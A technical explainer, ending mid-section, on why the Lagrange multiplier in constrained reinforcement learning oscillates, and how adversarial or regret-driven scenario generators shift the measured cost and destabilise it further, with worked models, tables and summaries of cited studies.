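# Lagrange multiplier instability in safe reinforcement learning when adversarial training scenarios keep changing

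## What do the multiplier and the scenario generator each do during training?

In safe reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward while keeping some measure of harm below a limit. For a simulated car, the reward might be progress along the route and the harm might be collisions. One standard method multiplies the harm by a weight, the Lagrange multiplier, and subtracts the result from the reward. Throughout training, the weight goes up when the agent has recently done more harm than the limit allows, and down when it has done less.

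A scenario generator supplies new situations as training goes on, and many generators favour those that the current agent handles badly. Researchers have mostly developed scenario generators and Lagrange multipliers separately. Combining them creates a difficulty because the multiplier responds to measured harm, which then depends on the generator's latest scenarios as well as on the agent's behaviour.

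### A reward, a cost and a budget

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, defines a CMDP as a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward function, a non-negative cost function, a cost threshold d, and a discount factor that makes later steps count for less. The agent's policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state.

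In Tomilin and colleagues' Point Goal task, a small robot moves from goal to goal across an arena full of hazards. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and every contact with a hazard adds to the per-episode cost. They set the budget, which is the limit on the expected per-episode cost, at 25.

The budget d limits the average cost per episode. An agent that incurs a cost of 200 in one episode out of ten and none in the other nine averages 20, which is within the budget. The benchmark's formal definition is stricter and requires the discounted cost to stay under d from every starting state, but the benchmark scores finished policies on undiscounted cost averaged over 128 episodes. J_C(π) is the expected cost per episode under policy π, and J_R(π) is the expected return, or total reward per episode. The problem is to maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

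The right weight for cost depends on the scenarios, so a fixed weight becomes a problem when the scenarios change during training. Tomilin and colleagues trained policies with PPO, a widely used policy-training algorithm, and subtracted cost from reward at a fixed weight of 1. The finished policies had costs of 10.2, 50.2 and 87.5 on the three difficulty levels of Point Goal. The robot was more cautious than it needed to be at the easiest level, and its cost reached three and a half times the budget at the hardest. *SafeDojo* (2026), a method for training robot-control models, rejects fixed weights for a related reason, because a trajectory with enough reward can still score higher than others after it has exceeded the budget.

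The Lagrangian method treats the weight as an unknown to solve for. It combines reward and constraint in one expression,

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0,

and looks for a policy that makes L as large as possible against a multiplier λ that makes it as small as possible. If the policy overspends, the bracket is positive and a larger λ lowers L, so λ rises. If the policy underspends, λ falls until it reaches zero. At a solution either the cost sits exactly at the budget, or λ is zero because the best policy stays inside the budget unprompted. One can read λ as a price: the reward the agent should be willing to give up to avoid one more unit of cost.

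### One training iteration

Primal-dual training approximates this solution by alternating between the policy (the primal variable) and the multiplier (the dual variable). An iteration begins with the agent running a batch of episodes under its current policy. The algorithm averages their costs to get an estimate of J_C(π), and then updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + K_I (estimated cost − d))

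The gain K_I is a small positive constant. Finally, the algorithm updates the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost, and the next iteration starts with new episodes. Some implementations update the policy before the multiplier, which makes little difference to what follows.

With a budget of 25, a measured cost of 40 and K_I = 0.001, the error is 15, so the update adds 0.015 and raises the multiplier λ from 0.100 to 0.115. If the measured cost then fell to 20, each update would subtract 0.005, and three updates would undo the rise. Because cost cannot be negative, λ cannot fall by more than 0.025 in one update at these settings, but it can rise by much more than that after a high-cost batch.

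A gain of this size is realistic. Tomilin and colleagues start λ at 0 and use a gain of 3 on the average cost per step, which for a 1,000-step episode is equivalent to a gain of 0.003 on the total cost.

To see how the multiplier affects behaviour, suppose the robot has two routes. The short one crosses a hazard field and yields a reward of 30 at a cost of 40. The long one avoids most of the field and yields 24 at a cost of 10. With λ at 0.1, the short route scores 26 and the long one 23, so the policy learns the short route. With λ at 0.3, the scores are 18 and 21, so it learns the long one. The two routes score equally at λ = 0.2. Starting from 0.1 and measuring a cost of 40 each time, the algorithm needs seven updates to raise λ above 0.2. The agent exceeds its cost limit throughout those updates, and λ doesn't rise any faster as the violation continues.

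Apart from the floor at zero, λ is the gain K_I times the sum of all past errors. Engineers call this integral control, hence the subscript in K_I. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) therefore treats the whole training process as a feedback loop that is prone to oscillation even when the scenarios are fixed.

When the mix of scenarios is fixed, the rule can still bring the cost close to its target. When Tomilin and colleagues raised the gain from 3 to 30 on the easiest version of Point Goal, the final cost rose only from 24.5 to 25.0. On a robotic arm task, the final cost varied more, at 24.0, 22.3 and 28.3 for gains of 3, 10 and 30. Each figure is an average of only three training runs, so the differences between them are weak evidence. The results do show the multiplier working roughly as intended in the setting it was designed for, where every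 batch of episodes comes from the same source.

### Where the scenarios come from

A scenario is everything about an episode that the simulator sets, rather than the agent, such as the map, the starting position, the placement of hazards and the behaviour of other cars. Researchers who work on games and mazes call it a level. *Lamarck's Driving School* (2026) describes curricula, adversarial training and replay of recorded traffic as the same learning problem with different distributions of training scenarios.

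Domain randomisation is the simplest case. The trainer draws scenarios at random, usually uniformly, from everything the simulator can produce, and the distribution never changes.

Unsupervised environment design (UED) makes the distribution depend on the agent. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, present it as a game between an adversary that selects levels and an agent that tries to solve them. The adversary needs a score by which to rank levels. An obvious candidate is the agent's failure, but a generator that rewards failure will soon produce mazes with no exit. The common choice is regret:

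regret of π on scenario x = best achievable return on x − return of π on x

If the best possible return on a maze is 30 and the agent gets 18, the regret is 12. On a maze with no exit, the best policy and the agent both get nothing, so the regret is zero. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) gives this as the reason a regret-maximising generator has no incentive to build unsolvable levels.

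The best achievable return is unknown, so regret has to be estimated. PAIRED, which introduced regret to UED, trains a second agent alongside the first and uses the gap between their returns as the estimate (*PACE*, 2026). Other methods use the highest return seen so far on the level in place of the best achievable return, one of the proxies that *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) reviews. Learnability is a different score that doesn't use the best return. If the agent solves a level with probability q, the level's learnability is q(1 − q), which peaks at 0.25 when q is 0.5 and falls to 0.09 when q is 0.9 or 0.1.

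Many systems select levels rather than design new ones for the agent. Prioritised level replay keeps a buffer of levels that the agent has already visited and draws the high-scoring ones more often. *DiscoGen* (2026) starts from a related method, which scores a large random batch of levels and then trains the agent on a mixture of the highest-scoring ones and uniformly random ones. Monette and colleagues note that such methods tend to work best with some unfiltered levels in the mixture. This matters for a cost estimate because the designer chooses the proportions of the mixture, and they shift the average.

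Driving research uses a version of this called closed-loop adversarial training. In *LLM-attacker*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2025) start from recorded traffic, choose one or more background vehicles as attackers, and compute trajectories that maximise the probability of a collision with the learning car. The driving policy trains on these scenarios, and the attackers' trajectories are then recomputed to target the improved policy. Formally, the policy maximises expected return while the attackers minimise it. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) describes the same loop, with scenarios generated on the fly against the latest policy. Mei and colleagues report that their policy had half the collision rate of one trained on normal scenarios.

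An unrestrained attacker can produce a crash that no driver could avoid, which is why researchers are interested in feasibility. *SaFeR* (2026), a scenario generator for testing driving systems, treats a scenario as feasible if it is hard but the car could in principle survive it, and uses a learned estimate of that boundary to avoid inevitable collisions. With a cost budget d, the natural definition is instead that some policy can get through the scenario at an expected cost of d or less. If the generator supplies only infeasible scenarios, the expected cost stays above d whatever the agent learns, and λ rises until it reaches the designer's cap, if there is one.

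Regret does not solve this problem, because it measures only reward. If a goal sits in the middle of a hazard field, the best achievable return may be 30 while a cautious agent gets 5. The regret is then 25, which makes this an excellent training level by that score, even if every path to the goal incurs a cost of 80. Regret therefore filters out levels where no agent can succeed, but not levels where succeeding requires exceeding the cost budget.

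### Two distributions, one budget

The notation J_C(π) leaves out all of this because it includes only the policy. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes expected cost as a function of both the policy and the environment's dynamics. We can similarly account for scenarios by defining J_C(π, p) as the expected per-episode cost of policy π when scenarios come from distribution p.

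Koprulu, Simão and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, provide a matching formal model, the contextual CMDP, which is a family of CMDPs with one member for each context x. The context sets the transition probabilities, reward, cost and starting states, but the budget is the same for every member. In their safety-maze example, the context is the goal's position and how close the agent must get to it. The agent observes the context and can adapt its behaviour to it.

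Their formulation distinguishes the target distribution from the training distribution. The target distribution φ is how often each context will occur in the task the designer cares about, and the final policy must satisfy J_C(π, φ) ≤ d. The training distribution p_k is the distribution of contexts that the generator supplies at iteration k. An adversarial curriculum is a sequence p_1, p_2, p_3, … in which each distribution responds to the agent's current weaknesses.

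Koprulu and colleagues also measure safety during training by adding up the amount by which expected cost exceeds the budget in each episode. They call this total the constraint violation regret, which is unrelated to the regret used in UED. Because they compute it under the training distributions, a curriculum can score well and still violate the constraint under φ.

Suppose a driving policy has an expected cost of 10 in light traffic and 60 when another car cuts across its path. In the target distribution, one scenario in ten is a cut-across, so J_C(π, φ) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 60 = 15, which is within a budget of 25. If the generator raises the share of these high-cost scenarios to six in ten, J_C(π, p_k) = 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 40, and the multiplier λ goes up by 0.015, as in the earlier calculation. If the generator then returns to one in ten, the measured cost drops to 15 and λ starts to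 fall by 0.010 per update, although the policy has stayed the same throughout.

The algorithm tunes λ to p_k, which the generator keeps changing, but the designer wants the budget to hold under φ. As a result, λ can be too high or too low for φ. For example, if early training included only light traffic, the measured cost would be 10, and the algorithm would lower λ before the agent had encountered a difficult driver.

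The multiplier also affects the generator. A higher λ makes the policy more cautious, which lowers its reward more in some scenarios than in others and so changes how a regret score ranks them. The generator may not settle down by itself either. Monette and colleagues point out that the theoretical guarantees for PAIRED apply only once the game has reached an equilibrium, and that nothing ensures it will.

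### How much work joins the two

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025), which presents a safe reinforcement learning benchmark that runs on the Doom video game engine, says that research on combining curricula with safe reinforcement learning "remains sparse". That is still a fair description as of October 2026, though it needs some updating.

Koprulu and colleagues' paper from the same year is still the closest to the problem, since their method accounts for the cost constraint when generating curricula. The 2026 *CRAX* benchmark includes curriculum experiments, which showed gains on some of its hardest tasks. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025) applies curricula for constrained agents to language models to shorten their chains of reasoning. In driving, *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines closed-loop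 adversarial traffic with a binary safety cost.

Other work shares part of this set-up. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) generates training states near the edge of the region where a policy is known to be safe. It uses no multiplier, and its guarantees assume that training trajectories represent those in deployment, which is less likely to hold under an adversarial curriculum. *SPiDR* (2025) studies cost budgets under domain randomisation, where the training distribution stays fixed. *TCRL* (2026) has an adversary and a cost constraint, but the adversary corrupts the agent's observations and does not change the scenario.

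No one seems to have tested for instability directly by training the same learner with the same budget, once on a fixed scenario distribution and once on an adversarial curriculum, and recording λ throughout. Without that experiment, the case for instability has to come from studies of the multiplier under fixed scenarios, studies of generators without a multiplier, and arithmetic like that above.

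## Why does the multiplier oscillate even when the scenarios do not change?

Suppose the scenarios stay the same and an agent starts training with λ too low, so its cost exceeds the budget. The update raises λ until it reaches the value that would eventually hold the cost at the budget. By then the policy has only started to respond, so the cost is still above the budget and λ keeps rising. λ stops rising when the cost gets back to the budget, but by then λ is too high. The agent becomes more cautious than it needs to be, and the cost falls below the budget. λ then comes down, passes the right value while the cost is still low, and ends up too low again.

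### A simple model of the cycle

A model with one number for the policy and one for the scenarios is enough to reproduce this. It is an illustration and not a fit to any training run. Let x be the policy's risk-taking and s the severity of the scenarios, and let the per-episode cost be x + s. Each unit of risk earns one unit of reward and adds one unit of cost, so the Lagrangian is x − λ(x + s − d), and its slope in x is 1 − λ. The policy climbs that slope at a learning rate η while the multiplier follows its usual rule:

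x' = η(1 − λ)

λ' = K_I (x + s − d)

A prime means the change per iteration. The agent increases its risk while λ is below 1 and reduces it while λ is above 1. The two equations are in equilibrium when λ = 1 and x = d − s. They leave out the constraint that λ cannot be negative, the sampling noise in the cost, and nearly everything about how a neural network learns.

Write y = x + s − d for the violation. With s fixed, y changes only because x does, so y' = η(1 − λ). Differentiating again gives y'' = −ηλ', and substituting the second equation gives

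y'' + ηK_I·y = 0.

This is the equation for a weight on a spring without friction. The pull towards the budget grows with the violation, but nothing slows the cost as it crosses the budget, so it oscillates forever. One full oscillation takes 2π/√(ηK_I) iterations, or about 63 for η = 1 and K_I = 0.01.

Take a budget of 25 and a severity of 5, and start with the cost exactly on budget and λ at 0. The solution is a cost of 25 + 10 sin(0.1k) and a multiplier of 1 − cos(0.1k) at iteration k:

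| Iteration | Cost | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 16 | 35 | 1 |
| 31 | 25 | 2 |
| 47 | 15 | 1 |
| 63 | 25 | 0 |

λ arrives at its correct value of 1 at the moment when the cost is at its worst. When the cost is back at 25, λ is twice what it should be. The multiplier peaks about 16 iterations after the cost does, which is a quarter of a cycle.

The average cost over the cycle is exactly 25, so a designer who checked only the average would conclude that the agent was staying within budget. But constraint violation regret grows by 200 in every cycle, because it does not let underspending offset overspending.

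The quarter-cycle lag also appears in real training. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) trained a simulated four-legged robot on a button-pressing task with a cost limit of 200. Under the standard update, the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, 90 degrees out of phase. Engineers associate that pattern with badly tuned integral control, and Stooke and colleagues proposed PID control instead. Their plot shows one example chosen to illustrate the problem, though they report seeing many others.

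### What makes the cycle die away

The frictionless spring is a special case of a result that predates deep reinforcement learning by decades. Platt and Barr (1988), in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, wanted a neural network to minimise a function f(x) while satisfying a constraint g(x) = 0. Here x stands for all of the network's adjustable values at once. In reinforcement learning, f would be minus the expected return and g would be J_C(π) − d. With α as the multiplier's learning rate, the notation that Stooke and colleagues use, the updates are

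x' = −∇f − λ∇g

λ' = α g(x)

where ∇f and ∇g are the gradients, the directions in which f and g increase fastest. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second into it gives

x'' + A x' + α g ∇g = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g.

The last term pulls the system back towards the constraint, like the spring. The middle term acts as friction, with a damping matrix A built from two Hessians, ∇²f and ∇²g. These are tables of second derivatives that describe how sharply f and g curve in each direction.

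Platt and Barr work out when the motion stops by defining an energy, the sum of a term for motion and a term for the stretch of the spring. With α included, the energy is ½|x'|² + ½αg², and it changes at the rate −x'ᵀA x'. If A is positive definite, meaning that x'ᵀA x' is positive for every direction of motion, the energy keeps falling while x moves. If x and λ also stay bounded, the system settles at a point that satisfies the constraint. Platt and Barr show that the system always settles this way for quadratic programming, where f is quadratic and g is piecewise linear.

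In the linear model, reward and cost are both linear in x, so their Hessians are zero and nothing damps the oscillation. Platt and Barr had a similar problem when they used their method to decode noisy signals. Their objective was linear, and the system oscillated without damping until they added a penalty on the squared constraint violation.

Some curvature in the reward changes the outcome. Suppose that each extra unit of risk earns a little less than the one before, so that the reward is x − 0.01x² instead of x. With η = 1 and K_I = 0.01, the equation becomes

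y'' + 0.02y' + 0.01y = 0.

The correct multiplier is now 0.6. The period is still about 63 iterations, but each swing is about half as large as the previous one, and after four cycles less than a tenth of the original swing is left. Diminishing returns to risk therefore stabilise the multiplier even though the update rule is the same.

Delay, by contrast, strengthens the oscillation. In the frictionless model, the amplitude stays constant if the algorithm updates λ first and then uses the new λ to update the policy. If both updates use values from the previous iteration, each cycle is about 37% larger than the last. With the curved reward, the oscillation still decays under the same delay, but more slowly, with each peak about 73% as high as the one before.

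A neural-network policy is not guaranteed to supply enough curvature of the right sign. Its expected return and cost are complicated functions of its parameters, and A can be negative in some directions, so that motion in those directions gains energy. A also contains λ, so the friction changes as the multiplier moves. Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, likewise attribute the instability of primal-dual training to a nonconvex Lagrangian, one that does not curve upwards everywhere when written as a quantity to minimise. They analyse curvature with respect to the agent's actions rather than its parameters, so their argument is related to Platt and Barr's but is not an application of it.

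### Choosing the gain

A designer can lower the gain K_I to try to reduce the oscillation, but more excess cost must then accumulate before λ reaches a given value. For λ to climb from 0 to 1, the errors must add up to 1/K_I. That is 100 units of excess cost at a gain of 0.01 and 400 at a gain of 0.0025, regardless of how the policy learns.

The frictionless model, started as before with the cost on budget and λ at 0, gives these values:

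| Gain K_I | Period (iterations) | Peak cost above budget | Change in λ if one batch overstates the cost by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 126 | 20 | 0.025 |
| 0.01 | 63 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 13 | 2 | 2.5 |

A low gain gives long, deep cycles, while a high gain keeps the cost close to the budget but passes the noise in each cost estimate straight into the penalty. At a gain of 0.25, one unlucky batch moves λ by two and a half times its correct value, and the policy then trains against a penalty that jumps from one iteration to the next.

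With the curved reward, a low enough gain removes the oscillation. At K_I = 0.0001, the cost rises above the budget once and returns without dipping below it, but it peaks at 22 above the budget around iteration 100 and takes almost 600 iterations to come back within 1 of the budget. At a gain of 0.01, the first peak is only 5 above the budget and comes at iteration 15, though smaller peaks follow. Convergence proofs rely on λ changing more slowly than the policy, which favours a low gain. Stooke and colleagues note that the agent may violate the constraint for many iterations before such a slow penalty takes full effect.

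The documentation for OmniSafe, a widely used library for safe reinforcement learning, similarly warns in *Lagrangian Methods* that large values for λ's learning rate or starting point may lead to low reward and small values to constraint violations, so users often struggle to find a compromise.

A gain that works well for one task may also work badly for another. If each unit of risk adds m units of cost instead of one, the model becomes y'' + m²ηK_I·y = 0, and doubling m halves the period. Platt and Barr describe the same effect more generally. Multiplying g by a constant does not change the solution, but as the constant grows, the system starts to oscillate, then oscillates faster and takes longer to converge.

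Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, built a method around this steepness. They argue that steep constraints make an agent overshoot, while flat ones need a stronger push, and that existing methods apply the same penalty to both. Whenever the agent is over budget, CSPO adds a term to the multiplier:

effective multiplier = λ + α × violation / ‖∇g‖²

In this formula, α sets the fraction of the violation that the extra term is meant to remove, and ‖∇g‖ is the steepness of the constraint. The implementation also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. In the linear model, ‖∇g‖ is m, and dividing by m² cancels the effect of steepness exactly, so the extra term lowers the cost at the same rate whether m is 1 or 10. It also acts immediately, whereas λ has to accumulate errors first. The term disappears once the agent is within budget, so it doesn't change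 the solutions of the original problem.

The conference abstract for *CSPO* reports returns under the constraint that are 15.6% higher on average than competing methods achieve on navigation and locomotion tasks. This supports the explanation only indirectly, because a higher return could have causes other than a steadier multiplier.

### Measurements on fixed tasks

The most useful evidence on the standard update comes from *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), which does not propose a replacement for it. The researchers used PPO on four navigation tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark (Circle, Goal, Button and Push), with a cost limit of 25. They first trained agents with λ fixed at a range of values and recorded the final return and cost. They took the value at which the cost curve crossed 25 as the optimal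 fixed multiplier, λ*. They then trained agents with automatic updates and compared the two approaches.

λ* differed from task to task, and the return dropped when λ was above it, so that only values close to λ* gave high returns. This sensitivity makes oscillation look expensive, since a cycling multiplier spends most of its time away from λ*. The standard update did oscillate during training. Yet by the last 5% of training, it had matched the fixed λ* on Circle and Goal and beaten it on Button and Push.

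Spoor and colleagues attribute this to the very different path that learning takes when λ varies. Periods of low λ may let the agent learn how to do the task before the penalty discourages it from trying. An oscillating multiplier can still produce a good policy. Spoor and colleagues also question whether reducing violations during training should be the main aim, since a designer could instead save and deploy the best policy from training.

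However, an average cost near 25 over the end of training does not show whether the multiplier has settled. If it is still oscillating, high and low costs cancel over each cycle and across runs that are at different points in their cycles.

An extended version of the study covers eight tasks and 2,480 training runs, with 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10 and ten random seeds for each setting. In four of the tasks, a simulated body must run as fast as possible under a speed constraint. With a cost limit of 25 on those four tasks, the automatic rules (the standard update and a PID version) finished with average costs between 16.8 and 29.8. The fixed λ*, which had taken hundreds of runs to find, finished much further from the limit, between 0.5 and 6.3, and so was far more cautious than necessary. Spoor and colleagues attribute small deviations of this kind to the smoothing they applied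 when estimating λ*.

The spread was wide, however. On the HalfCheetah task, one automatic rule had a cost of 16.8 ± 28.3. Spoor and colleagues point out that a method can satisfy the limit on average while individual runs break it, and they ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than they need.

### Explanations from 2026

Several papers from 2026 report oscillation on fixed tasks and explain it with factors that the linear model leaves out. Each paper also introduces a remedy, so its authors had an interest in baselines that oscillate. Belouadah and colleagues attribute the oscillation to the delay between a violation and the penalty that corrects it, which they call the "dual-lag effect". *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* also attributes it to phase lag, together with sensitivity to parameter settings, and reports both problems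 in PID Lagrangian methods too.

Cheng and colleagues identify errors in the cost estimate as another cause of oscillation. Their agents learn off-policy, reusing experience from older versions of the policy. A neural network uses that experience to estimate the current policy's future cost. Its estimates are poor early in training, so the multiplier responds to estimation errors as well as real violations.

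They are also concerned about how strongly the policy reacts to λ. In their formulation, the agent picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(score/β), where the score is reward minus λ times cost and β is a temperature that controls randomness. The reaction can be sharp for the robot choosing between a short route at a cost of 40 and a long one at a cost of 10. With β = 1, the robot takes the short route 95% of the time at λ = 0.1, half the time at λ = 0.2 and 5% of the time at λ = 0.3. The expected costs are 38.6, 25 and 11.4, respectively. A multiplier of 0.2 therefore meets a budget of 25 exactly, but an error of 0.1 in either direction changes the expected cost by more than 13.

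Cheng and colleagues trained diffusion policies, which generate an action by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. One version used the standard Lagrangian and the other an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a penalty on the squared violation. The multiplier stayed unstable in the standard version, but in the augmented version it was much steadier and eventually fell to zero, with the agent inside its limit. Since both versions used diffusion policies, the comparison points to the form of the Lagrangian as a cause. However, the same penalty brought no consistent improvement when they added it to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard off-policy algorithm with a simpler kind of policy.

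Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, study a stricter problem in which the agent must be safe in every state and not just on average. Each state needs its own multiplier, so a neural network takes the state as input and returns the penalty. They describe the same cycle of too little penalty followed by overshoot, and they argue that the network makes it worse in two ways. It generalises from hazardous states to safe ones nearby and penalises those too. And even though the task stays the same, the agent visits different states as its policy changes, so the network trains on different data and can lose the penalties it learned for hazards that are still there.

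## What does a changing scenario generator do to the cost estimate?

On a fixed task, the measured cost changes because the policy has changed or because one batch of episodes happens to be costlier than another. A scenario generator adds a third cause. If ε is the sampling error in a batch, the measured cost is J_C(π, p) + ε, and its change from one iteration to the next is the sum of three parts:

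| Part | Size |
|---|---|
| Policy | J_C(π_new, p_new) − J_C(π_old, p_new) |
| Scenarios | J_C(π_old, p_new) − J_C(π_old, p_old) |
| Noise | ε_new − ε_old |

In the earlier driving example, the policy has a cost of 10 in light traffic and 60 when another car cuts across. The generator raises the share of cut-across scenarios from one in ten to six in ten. In the same iteration, the policy improves, and its cost in a cut-across falls to 50. The scenario part is +25, because the old policy's expected cost rises from 15 to 40. The policy part is −6, because the improvement lowers the expected cost from 40 to 34. If the first batch overstated the cost by 2 and the second understated it by 1, the noise part is −3.

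The measured cost therefore rises from 17 to 33. With a budget of 25 and a gain of 0.001, λ falls by 0.008 after the first batch and rises by 0.008 after the second. Yet the policy has become safer, and its expected cost under the target distribution has fallen from 15 to 14.

The multiplier update uses only the total, so λ would rise by the same amount if the policy had become reckless in unchanged traffic and produced a measured cost of 33. To tell the two cases apart, the algorithm would also have to run the old policy on the new scenarios, which standard primal-dual training does not do.

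The generator also affects how noisy the cost estimate is. In a batch of 50 episodes, chance variation in the number of cut-acrosses gives the old policy's average cost a standard deviation of 2.1 when cut-acrosses make up one in ten of the generator's scenarios, and 3.5 when they make up six in ten.

### How far the scenarios can move the average

The scenario part has a simple upper limit. The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is half the sum, over all scenarios, of the absolute change in probability. If the per-episode cost always lies between 0 and C_max, then for any fixed policy

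|J_C(π, p_new) − J_C(π, p_old)| ≤ C_max × TV(p_new, p_old).

When the distribution changes, some scenarios gain probability and others lose it. The total gain and the total loss both equal TV. The average cost changes most if every scenario that gains probability has cost C_max and every scenario that loses it has cost zero, which gives the bound.

Suppose C_max is 100 and the generator replaces 20% of the scenarios. The mean cost can then change by up to 20, enough to raise a policy's mean cost from 10 to 30 and exceed a budget of 25. Random replacement would rarely change it this much, since the old and new scenarios would have similar costs on average. An adversary that searches for high-cost failures pushes the change towards the upper bound. Replacing 2% of the scenarios in each of ten iterations can also move the mean by a total of 20.

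The driving experiments by Mei and colleagues give some idea of how large the scenario part is in practice, because they tested the same finished policies on different sets of scenarios. These are the crash rates, averaged over three training runs:

| Training scenarios | Normal traffic | One attacker | Two attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 22.6% | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Recorded traffic and two-attacker versions | 8.8% | 18.0% | 23.8% |

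If a crash costs 1, each crash rate equals the expected cost per episode. Going from normal traffic to two attackers raised the second policy's crash rate by 15 percentage points, slightly more than the 13.8 points by which adversarial training lowered the crash rate in normal traffic. This policy would meet a budget of 0.2 crashes per episode against one attacker but exceed it against two.

### The cost path under each kind of generator

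None of the generator studies below trained an agent under a cost budget. They document how the scenarios changed, and the effect on measured cost is an inference from those changes.

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) notes that generators that minimise the agent's return tend to choose impossible levels. Whether this raises the measured cost depends on whether failure incurs a cost. A maze with no exit and no hazards gives the agent no reward and no cost, so λ would fall. In driving, failure usually means a crash. *CAT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), which presents a method for closed-loop adversarial training, shows that minimising the return is equivalent to maximising the probability of a collision if the car keeps heading for its destination and any collision ends the episode. Under those conditions, the cost should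 rise, and stay above the budget once the scenarios become infeasible. *CAT* tries to avoid infeasible scenarios by limiting attackers to trajectories that are plausible under a traffic model.

A regret-maximising generator could make the measured cost oscillate. The agent tries to reduce regret while the generator tries to increase it, much as the policy and the multiplier push the Lagrangian in opposite directions. The generator might concentrate on left turns until the agent masters them, switch to right turns that the agent has neglected, and then switch back. If left turns have a higher cost than right turns, the measured cost would rise and fall with the curriculum. Monette and colleagues argue that PAIRED is unlikely to reach an equilibrium when both the generator and the agent are neural networks, which makes such cycles plausible but does not demonstrate them.

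There is direct evidence of other kinds of instability. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, trained PAIRED on a car-racing task in which the generator designs each track by placing 12 control points. The second agent, which PAIRED uses to estimate regret, did well even on very simple tracks. The main agent did not, so simple tracks kept producing high regret and the generator had no incentive to make harder ones. Track complexity dropped sharply after 2 million steps, and after 5 million the main agent still could not drive round tracks. Training had become stuck rather than oscillating, although Mediratta and colleagues call this a "never-ending cycle of degenerate levels".

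In maze experiments by Mediratta and colleagues, the generator's designs narrowed to a small range before training finished. When such a generator shifts to different designs, most of the batch changes at once, and the average cost can jump. The researchers got better results by rewarding the generator for variety and by having the main agent imitate the second agent. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) still saw reduced diversity in learned generators despite a strong reward for variety, and they report that these generators usually do worse than level replay.

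A regret-maximising generator can also settle on the wrong levels. Beukman and colleagues describe two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent, one with the goal on the left and the other on the right. The correct turn earns 1 and the wrong turn −1. The agent can only guess, so its average return is 0 and its regret stays at 1. Ordinary mazes have a regret of at most 0.9, so the generator eventually supplies only the T-shaped ones, half of each kind. The scenario part of the change in cost is then zero, but λ responds only to the cost in two unusual mazes.

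Monette and colleagues prove convergence for a version of the game in which the generator picks from a fixed, finite set of levels, receives a bonus for variety, and learns much faster than the agent. The proof covers an agent with a fixed objective, but when an agent is trained with a multiplier, its objective changes whenever λ does.

Level replay should produce slower changes. If a buffer holds 4,000 equally likely levels and the generator replaces 40 of them per iteration, the replacements can move the mean cost by at most 1 when C_max is 100, though rescoring the old levels can move it further. A more immediate problem is that prioritised level replay alternates between batches of new random levels and batches from the buffer. If the random levels have an average cost of 15 and the replayed ones 40, a multiplier updated after every batch will fall by 0.010 after each random batch and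 rise by 0.015 after each replayed one. The designer has to decide which batches count towards the cost estimate.

Replay does not necessarily select hard levels either. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) examined the scores that two common replay methods use to approximate regret. They sorted 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task by how often a trained agent solved them. One score did not correlate with learnability and rose slightly with the success rate. The other was only weakly related to learnability and was often high for levels the agent had already mastered. If mastered levels also have low costs, replaying them would lower the measured cost and, in turn, λ.

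Rutherford and colleagues proposed selecting levels by learnability instead. With their default settings, the algorithm keeps the 1,000 most learnable of 5,000 random levels, mixes them equally with new random ones, and repeats the selection every 50 policy updates. The measured cost should fall as the agent learns the selected levels, then jump when the next set arrives. Because half of each batch is always random, a refresh can change the level distribution by a total variation distance of at most 0.5.

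In closed-loop adversarial driving, the attackers respond to the policy directly. For each recorded scene, Zhang and colleagues store the learning car's most recent trajectories. When the scene comes up again, a traffic model proposes candidate trajectories for the attacker, and the algorithm picks the one that best combines plausibility with likelihood of hitting the stored trajectories. The learning car then drives against that attack, and the algorithm stores its new trajectory. Within each scene, the cost should follow a sawtooth, falling as the policy learns to avoid an attack and rising when the algorithm finds another. With 400 scenes drawn at random, each comes up about once every 400 episodes, so an attack may target behaviour that is already out of date.

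### How the multiplier changes the scenarios

Besides the outside causes described so far, the multiplier λ also changes the scenarios. It affects the agent's regret, which affects the scenarios the generator produces next, and the cost of those scenarios then changes λ.

The robot that chooses between a short route (reward 30, cost 40) and a long one (reward 24, cost 10) shows how this can go wrong. Suppose some levels contain its hazard field and others are open. On open levels, the robot earns 26 of a possible 30 at a cost of 5, so its regret is always 4.

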